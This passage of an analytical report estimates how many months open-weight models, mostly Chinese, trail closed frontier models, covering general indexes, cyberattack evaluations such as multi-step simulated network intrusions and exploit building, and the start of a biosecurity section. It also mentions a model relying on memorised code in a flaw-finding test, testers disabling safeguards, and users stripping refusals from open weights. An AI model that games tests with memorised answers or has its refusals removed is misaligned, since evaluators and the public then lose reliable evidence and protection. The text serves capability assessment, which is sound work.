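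The most careful early estimate came from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter article written within days of the announcement. It measured K3's lag on each scale by the ages, on 16 July, of the closed models that scored just below and just above it. On the Artificial Analysis index, these were Opus 4.8 (49 days old) and Fable 5 (37 days old), so K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. With a preliminary Epoch score of 155.5, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In Epoch's first tests, it also trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

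The article gave more weight to the Epoch figure because 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agentic tasks and short coding problems, the areas where Chinese developers had improved most. For misuse, the relevant lag is either figure plus the eleven days that Moonshot waited before publishing the weights. K3 had probably caught up in some kinds of coding, but the claim that it had caught up in general rested mostly on one index and on tests that its developer selected.

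Mozilla published the first edition of its report on open-source AI in the same week as the K3 announcement. It put the performance gap at 3% and said open models were "no longer playing catch-up". The second edition, in September, was more restrained. According to Tom's Hardware, it put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 months behind on METR's task lengths. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. However, the 4.4-month estimate rests on METR's published data, and Epoch AI had found nearly the same lag.

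### Autumn 2026 and the eighteen points

In November, the press reported both that the gap had narrowed and that it had widened. The day after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again. Its evidence was that K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

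Three weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* described Chinese developers as falling back, citing an eighteen-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index between Claude Fable 5.2 (65) and K3.1 Pro (47). Mozilla's September report had put the gap at three points, but Artificial Analysis had since rebuilt its index so that developers could not train on most of the test. It had also added benchmarks on which Chinese models did worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Western companies had released stronger models in the same weeks. Separating these causes would require the September models' scores on the November version. The three-point gap may itself have understated the lag, since Epoch AI has noted that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

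The same article suggested the lag could be up to nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. It also cited Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but that figure comes from Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on an index built only from cyber tests.

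In December, the usual estimate was again six or seven months. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, said that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave six to seven months, relying on Epoch's seven-month average, whose data end in December 2025. It suggested adding two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while, though this delay matters only for a race between countries, not for what the public can download. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argued that people still believe China is about to win, despite a year of evaluations that consistently put it behind, partly because of the shock of R1.

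Raschka put K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days as of 3 December, about half the 177 days he gave for Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon. The 177 days are the time since Claude Fable 5's release.

### The estimates side by side

In the table, "score gap" means a difference in test results at one date, which has no length in months until someone converts it.

| Estimator | Date | Models compared | Scale | What the number measures | Result |
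|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Nov 2024 | Best open-weight and best closed | Several benchmarks | Lag | About a year |
| CAISI | Sept 2025 | Three DeepSeek, four American | 19 benchmarks | Score gap | Best American model solves over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed since 2023 | ECI | Matching time, averaged over levels of ability | 3.5 months |
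| CAISI | Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | Eight benchmarks | Score gap | From 1.3 points ahead to 33.5 behind |
| Epoch AI | Data to Dec 2025 | Best Chinese and best American since 2023 | ECI | Current lag, averaged over days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford AI Index | 2026 | Best Chinese and best American | Arena votes | Score gap | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the closed frontier | Its own assessment | Lag | 3 to 6 months |
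| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | IRT on 16 benchmarks | Distance between trend lines | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed, Jan to May | ECI | Current lag, averaged over days | 4 months (6 if strict) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Chinese and American | Benchmark performance | Score gap | 6% |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and its closest closed rivals | Artificial Analysis index; ECI | Age of those rivals at K3's announcement | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 4.4 to 5.3 months |
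| SemiAnalysis | Aug 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Four agentic benchmarks | Matching time | 4.8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Sept 2026 | Open-weight and closed | METR task length; Artificial Analysis index | Distance between fitted curves; score gap | 4.4 months; 3 points |
| Tom's Hardware | Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | Rebuilt Artificial Analysis index | Score gap | 18 points |
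| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Release-day lag; current lag | 64 days; 93 days |

### Narrowing or widening

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures are weak evidence that the gap widened, although Epoch AI called the second gap slightly larger. The October figure was really 3.5 months, its margin of error easily includes the May figure, and Epoch AI changed how it averaged in between. The individual scores in the May 2026 table are better evidence because they all come from one edition of the index.

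In that table, open-weight models fell further behind in the second half of 2025, and the gap then held steady through May 2026. When Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in late July 2025, it was less than 2 points behind the best closed model. By the end of December the gap was 7.7 points, because OpenAI and Google had each released stronger models while the best open-weight score had risen by less than one point. On 28 May 2026 the gap was still between 7 and 8 points, although open-weight developers had gained 5 points since December. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap to about 4.5 points, if its preliminary score holds.

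The release-day lags follow a similar path. On Epoch's scores, Qwen3-235B was 100 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 229 days behind in December, Kimi K2.5 173 in January, Kimi K2.6 153 in April and K3 144 in July. The lag shrank slightly with each new open-weight leader in 2026, but none came as close as Llama 3.1 405B or R1, which were about a month behind on Epoch's strict count.

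The time open-weight developers take to match a closed model fell sharply after GPT-4 and has not fallen further since. They needed 16 months to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about six months, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 after nine, and open-weight developers matched GPT-5 after eight.

SemiAnalysis argues instead that the time open-weight models need to catch the first closed model of each era has halved twice, to eight and a half months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agentic ones. This trend rests on only three data points, and the last depends on counting Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agentic era. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and scores no higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5, which was already three and a half months old. Starting from GPT-5 would give a lag of eight months and no second halving. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because experts found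 it the first reliable agent, which is a good reason if the concern is agentic work. But even on the firm's own tests, open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which was released two and a half weeks after Opus 4.5.

Raschka's count is the best evidence for the autumn of 2026 because it covers both of Moonshot's large releases with one method. By that count, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights appeared in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The lag shrank during the same months in which the Artificial Analysis gap grew from three points to eighteen.

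## Why the estimates disagree, and which to trust for what

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a release-day lag and a current lag are different quantities. But estimates also differ for the same model on the same day. They put DeepSeek V4 Pro either two or eight months behind. For GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, they range from 19 days to six months. Most of the errors behind these spreads have a known direction, so a reader who knows an estimate's method can often tell whether it is too long or too short.

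### Which tests, and whether the model has seen them

In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own test suite and found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's report on the model gave a lag of three to six months, so DeepSeek also seems to think its scores understate the lag.

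These are five of CAISI's nine results. In the third column, "no" means the questions are not on the internet, although a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 set.

| Test | Subject | Public questions? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
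| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 or 34 points on the two held-out benchmarks, but by only 7 on SWE-Bench Verified, which, like PortBench, tests software engineering. One explanation is contamination, in which test questions published online end up in a model's training data and its score partly reflects memory. If open-weight models are more contaminated than closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

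Contamination can't explain everything, though, because the widest gap in the table, 39 points, is on a public test. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini also scored within three points of V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified (73%), PortBench (41%) and the hacking challenges (32%). If memorised answers had raised V4 Pro's SWE-Bench score much more than GPT-5.4 mini's, V4 Pro should have fallen behind on PortBench. The margins of error are several points wide, so there could still be a moderate effect. But the three tests with wide gaps are also the hard ones, and tests that every strong model has nearly mastered, including several biology tests, will always show a short lag.

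Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag vary in a similar way. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then 61 and 19 days old. yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index to match it with GPT-5.4, from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches its overall ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, 18 points below Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

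A broader comparison of public and private tests, from WeirdML, covers nine public and eight private benchmarks. It divides each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and counts the months from the first closed model to reach each step to the first open-weight one, which gives about 110 measurements of the lag. In the spring of 2026, the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both sets, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

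Most of the group's caveats suggest that its lag estimate from private benchmarks is too long. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath questions, and the ARC tests have passed through closed developers' services, so closed models may have reached some score thresholds early through memorization. Testers also run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold first by luck. Every benchmark in the group's reasoning category is private, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from secrecy and how much from task type.

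The public-test data has weaknesses too. Developers themselves reported many of the scores for older tests such as MMLU. Claude Opus 4.7 first chose which data points to keep, and the researchers changed its choices only by restoring some it had dropped. They suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that make good benchmarks, but they call this speculation.

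WeirdML, a private benchmark, gives one of the longest lags on record. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-R1 passed the preview of OpenAI's o1 four months after the preview's release. On WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after eleven months, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released strong models by then. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they rest on very few models.

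The mix of subjects in an index matters as well. Using models scored on both indexes, scaling01 worked out a formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores into Epoch scores. It predicted 158.3 for Kimi K3, but Epoch's first tests gave 155.5, a gap equivalent to 2.4 months at 14 points a year. That gap is within the formula's margin of error, so K3 alone is weak evidence, but V4 Pro also looks much better on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, an online post, plots the whole history of the lag on Epoch's index. Its curve is clearly different from the one in a chart based on Artificial Analysis, where the lag collapsed in the most recent months.

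At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60. That 8-point gap is a poor guide to the gap in hacking, which was 39 points.

The reliability of an estimate depends partly on who chose the tests and whether most strong models score above 90% on them. If most models do, the lag is probably longer than the estimate. If the tests are private, it also matters which developers have seen them.

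### How testers run the models

The developer of a closed model runs it for the tester and has a strong incentive to run it well. To test an open-weight model, the tester has to set it up on their own hardware or rent it from a hosting company, and mistakes in either setup can lower the score. These mistakes tend to make the lag look longer than it is.

Private benchmarks are the most exposed to hosting errors. Testers do not want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so the WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes run a model slightly wrong. Comparing several hosts catches some of these faults, but subtle ones are hard to find, and nobody has measured their effect on the estimated lag in months. Poor hosting could explain part of the difference between private and public benchmark results.

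As with V4 Pro, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself, rather than through an outside host, and reproduced some of the developer's published scores. This is good evidence that the model itself works properly, but weaker evidence about long tasks, where the result also depends on the software that lets the model use tools. CAISI used the same general-purpose agent software for every model, and tuning that software for GLM-5.2 might improve the model's results.

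Small changes in test settings can greatly change the measured gap. Z.ai recommends a mathematics prompt that tells the model how to lay out its answer, and CAISI found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 was at most 1.4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have found a gap several times larger and might have attributed it to the model's ability.

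Testers also limit how many tokens of text a model may read and write on each task. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench, counting output in full and input at a discount. A tight limit hurts models that need more tokens to reach an answer, and scaling01 says that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. The best evidence on limits comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body. AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million on a larger set. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the lag did not change.

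AISI nevertheless says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. "Slightly" fits the evidence on limits, but it is AISI's judgement, not a measurement. An attacker who spends weeks adapting one model could gain more than a tester who spends a few days on each.

CAISI ran the American models in its GLM-5.2 report with their safety filters switched off, so they scored higher on hacking tasks than they would for an ordinary customer. This overstates the lag for a customer choosing between open-weight and closed models, but it is the right choice for biological security, where the question is how much ability the filters are holding back. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, though a determined user could remove them from the open-weight models.

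Testers can sometimes measure less when only the developer can run a model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, nobody else could run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published four days before the weights were released, so it covers only a selection of tests. Its overall cyber score for K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. An estimate from a model's first week may be too high or too low, so it is worth checking whether the tester updated it after the weights were released.

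### Which closed model counts as the frontier

Nearly all the published estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, the source of Epoch AI's four-month figure, Edwards and Emberson (2026) warn that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. When that happens, the figure understates the lag behind the strongest existing models.

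Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how far restricted models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic opened it to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, and its own staff had used a version, possibly an earlier one, since 24 February. scaling01 estimates that it would score 161 on Epoch's index, with a margin of error from 158 to 166. The best public model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. The first public model that was arguably as good was either OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), released on 23 April, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (160), released on 9 June. The restricted model was therefore 16 to 63 days ahead of the public frontier. Counting from 24 February adds 42 days, for a lead of about two to three and a half months. ChinaTalk's suggestion of adding two months for models kept in-house is at the low end of that range.

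This time lengthens the matching time for the newest abilities, but not every lag. K3 scored well below Mythos Preview and about level with closed models that had been on sale for months, so its release-day lag is the same whether or not Mythos Preview counts. On the scale Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November, at most 148 days after Fable 5's release. If Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, selected users had by then had that level of ability for up to 211 days, which makes the matching time up to about seven months instead of five.

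scaling01 had expected a longer wait. Extending the trends on Epoch's index, it projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, and that Moonshot alone would need eight and a half. K3.1 Pro beat those projections only if it does as well on Epoch's index as on Raschka's scale. K3 did not, since it was seven weeks further behind on Epoch's scores.

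The estimated lag also depends on whether one compares trend lines or individual models. scaling01 fitted lines through the best Chinese and the best American models, which put China 6.1 months behind on Epoch's index and 2.9 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Both lags are longer than those scaling01 found by comparing K3 with its nearest rivals (4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index and 1.2 to 1.6 on Artificial Analysis's). K3 was better than the trend predicted, and fitting a line smooths out part of a sudden improvement. CAISI's eight-month estimate also compares trend lines. Trend lines are the better guide to how fast a country is progressing, but they can misjudge a newly released model.

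### Who is making the estimate

Developers have a reason to report a short lag, and they choose which test results to publish. Moonshot's 35 published results for K3 included no tests of long documents and none of advanced mathematics, where Epoch AI soon found the model weak.

CAISI, by contrast, may have an interest in finding a long lag. Its parent, the US Commerce Department, also restricts Chinese access to AI chips, and a long lag would suggest that this policy works. CAISI announced in the title of its first release on DeepSeek that it had found "Shortcomings and Risks". Outsiders also can't check PortBench, one of the tests behind its V4 Pro estimate, because CAISI wrote the test itself and keeps the questions private. In May it promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report on GLM-5.2 gave only a short paragraph.

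CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. If so, it could not have run thirty tests on V4 Pro and reported the nine that made the model look worst. But committing in advance doesn't show that the suite was a fair choice, or that each subject should count equally. The suite also changed between reports. CAISI's overall score for V4 Pro in May included ARC-AGI-2, on which the model did badly, but its July score for GLM-5.2 left that test out. Some of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests.

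Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a published test soon becomes contaminated. Comparing the results with those from other tests is a better check, and so far they agree. Epoch AI's index gives the same match for V4 Pro. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own short hacking tasks and found it comparable to Opus 4.6, the same model that CAISI had matched it with in cyber. CAISI also published results unfavorable to American companies, such as V4 Pro costing less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. The eight-month figure for V4 Pro is therefore credible, but only as an estimate for one model on hard tasks.

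### Choosing an estimate

No single figure suits every question, so the table pairs common questions with the kind of estimate that fits each. The release-day figure comes from Raschka's count, in which most open-weight models came out two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. None of the figures is specific to biology.

| Question | Estimate to use | Recent figure | What to watch for |
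|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the ability that people can now download? | Release-day lags, averaged over several models | 2 to 6 months (Raschka) | Too short if developers have trained for the tests |
| How far ahead are public closed models today? | Current lag, counted strictly | 6 months in early 2026 (Edwards and Emberson); 93 days on 3 December (Raschka) | The two figures use different scales |
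| How will one open-weight model do on hard, unfamiliar tasks? | Independent tests, some of them held out | 8 months for V4 Pro, 6 for GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Too long if the tester ran the model badly |
| Is an open-weight model good enough for everyday work? | Score gap on an index of practical tasks | 18 points in November (Tom's Hardware) | Don't convert points into months |
| How far behind is China as a country? | Distance between trend lines, plus the time American models stay in-house | 6 to 8 months, plus about 2 to 3.5 | The in-house time comes from one model |
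| How long did restrictions hold back a particular ability? | Matching time, from the first restricted use, on tests of that ability | Up to 7 months for Mythos Preview's general level | A general index may be wrong for one subject |

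## A lag measured in one dangerous subject: cyber attack

The government testers AISI and CAISI have both published estimates, in months, of how far open-weight models trail in one dangerous subject, cyberattack. American developers restrict it much as they restrict biology. CAISI also measured the same models' general lag, so readers can see how far off that figure would have been if used for cyberattack.

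### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the likeliest leaders among open-weight models, with a series of closed ones.

AISI's 70 short tasks each need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little experience of security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at all four levels. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, puts V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so its lag could be as long as eight and a half months.

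AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The main network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyberattack. AISI summarizes the lag as four to seven months, but V4 Pro's result on the network implies at least seven.

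The longer lag on the network attack must come from something the attack requires that the 70 short tasks miss. Opus 4.6 faced the same 32 steps, so if GLM-5.2 equalled it in every skill the attack needs, it should have got as far. Small differences in reliability compound over 32 steps. A model that completes each step 98% of the time gets through all of them 52% of the time, and one that completes each step 95% of the time gets through only 19% of the time. This widens the gap in score but does not lengthen the lag. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 met a step that was too hard for it or had trouble keeping to a plan through such a long attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks that open-weight models generalise less well than their test scores suggest.

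Other testers found a similar pattern. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model did better on short tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research. In November, the testing company Vals had a DeepSeek model and a restricted OpenAI model try to break into two simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model reached 73% of the goals and OpenAI's 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was larger on the harder network, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another. DeepSeek's model reached 21 of the 31 goals there, and OpenAI's reached 27.

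AISI calls its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has only a few networks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show how far a model can get in a poorly guarded system.

The study also suggests that the lag has shortened. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it used internal evaluations that outsiders can't check, and the 2026 figure comes from two models. The drop is still large enough to be believable.

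The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it stalls at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3's results on cyberattack tests were much weaker than its general scores. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

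On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. K3's one success is good evidence that it can complete the attack, but with so few attempts it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

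The two institutes did not estimate a lag in months from these preliminary results. All 41 flaws behind K3's overall cyber score are in one piece of software, so the score covers a narrow skill. But K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 on both tests and clearly behind the American models.

### GLM-5.3: four months or six to seven

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks after K3's weights appeared. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, although the two share a base model. An ability in one subject can evidently improve a great deal in two months. According to KrASIA, Z.ai says the ability emerged as it expanded the model's later training. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry had suggested, without proof, that GLM-5.2 was distilled from American models.

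Published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, put it at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's cyber index matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

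Part of the difference may come from counting to different dates. The table gives the ages of the closed models that GLM-5.3 could plausibly match, both on the approximate day its weights appeared and on the day Lee and Barry published.

| Closed model | Release | Age on 28 August | Age on 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 6.7 months | 8.3 months |
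| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | 7 April 2026 | 4.7 months | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 4.2 months | 5.8 months |

NIST's estimate of four months fits GPT-5.5, counting to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months fits Mythos Preview if they counted to October, or the two February models if they counted to August. Their colleagues Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that today's best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests October. If so, both estimates imply that GLM-5.3 was about as good as the closed models of April, and most of the difference between them comes from the seven weeks between the weights' release and the October date. If Lee and Barry counted to August, they disagree with NIST about whether GLM-5.3 was much better than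 the February models.

Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 roughly matches the closed models of April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic published these results as a warning about open weights, so it had a reason to stress how strong GLM-5.3 is. Z.ai had a reason to do the same, but its own comparison puts GLM-5.3 well behind Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model in the line. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek) gives Z.ai's figures as 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and 130 completed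 tasks against 247 on a similar test. Mythos 5 came out in June, so GLM-5.3 could trail it by this much and still match the April models.

The choice of tests probably accounts for some of the difference too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most measure attacks on known flaws, but the index also includes AISI's simulated networks and Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2's cyber ability used four benchmarks, none of which tested a long attack on a network. If CAISI used the same four for GLM-5.3, it left out the tasks on which open-weight models trail furthest.

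Irregular's own test of GLM-5.3 shows that it still trails far behind on those tasks. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3 Codex completed none, so GLM-5.3 seems to have overtaken at least one of the February models even on these tasks, though Irregular may not have tested the two in the same way.

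Irregular also found that, on a test of finding flaws planted in public code, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This is a reason to distrust some high scores, but Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

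The best estimate of GLM-5.3's lag in building attacks from known flaws is around four to five months at release. Its lag on complete attacks is probably longer, but no tester has published an estimate of how many months it is.

### The cyber lag beside the general one

CAISI provides the cleanest comparison, because it measured both lags for GLM-5.2 with one method. The table sets its figures beside AISI's.

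| Model | General lag | Cyber lag, mostly short tasks | Cyber lag, attack on a simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months (AISI) | At least 7 months (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI and AISI) | Just under 7 months (AISI) |

The general lag overestimated the cyber lag by two or three months on short tasks, and underestimated it by about a month for GLM-5.2 on the network. In this small sample, the length of the task mattered as much as the subject. The lag in other subjects can also differ from the general lag. In September, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, when its latest estimate of the general lag was four months.

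A model can trail by only a short time and still be much less capable. On CAISI's hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39% against GPT-5.5's 71%, although GPT-5.5 was only 54 days older. On a test of graduate-level science, the same two models scored 91% and 96%. Closed models improved very quickly at cyberattack in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability (with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. A four-month lag therefore left open models much further behind in cyberattack than it would have in a subject where closed models were barely improving.

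The best closed models have since moved on to harder targets. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers results AISI reported in December on a better-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run lasted 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

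OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight developers again need four to seven months, a downloadable model could match this result between January and April 2027. The pattern on long attacks makes the later end more likely. AISI warned in July that its estimates do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close to reproducing one of those jumps, in building attacks from known flaws. AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about any other subject from its cyber results, and that includes biology.

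## How far behind open-weight models are in biology

No organisation appears to have published a lag in months measured on biology tests, partly because researchers have often left out the relevant models. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the most rigorous studies of whether AI could help someone develop a biological weapon did not include Chinese systems, and most leading open-weight models are Chinese. But some biology tests have been run on both open-weight and closed models, and the scores suggest that in July 2026 the best open-weight models were at most about three months behind on everyday laboratory knowledge and more than seven months behind on knowledge that only a few specialists have.

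### The four months that SecureBio quotes

The closest thing to a published figure comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that writes many of the biology tests AI companies use. Its post *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only around four months ahead of open-weight ones, without giving a source. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, cites Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI for the claim that open-weight models trail in capability. The four-month figure is therefore almost certainly Epoch AI's average on its general index, not a result from biology tests. That average rises to six months under a strict comparison.

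SecureBio's main argument in the post rests on its own data. Its researchers gave 52 models 542 prompts, 398 of which they had judged a model should refuse for ordinary users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of the 398, and the best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47%. But SecureBio's conclusion that strong refusals in closed models offer little security also depends on how short the lag is, and it took that figure from another source.

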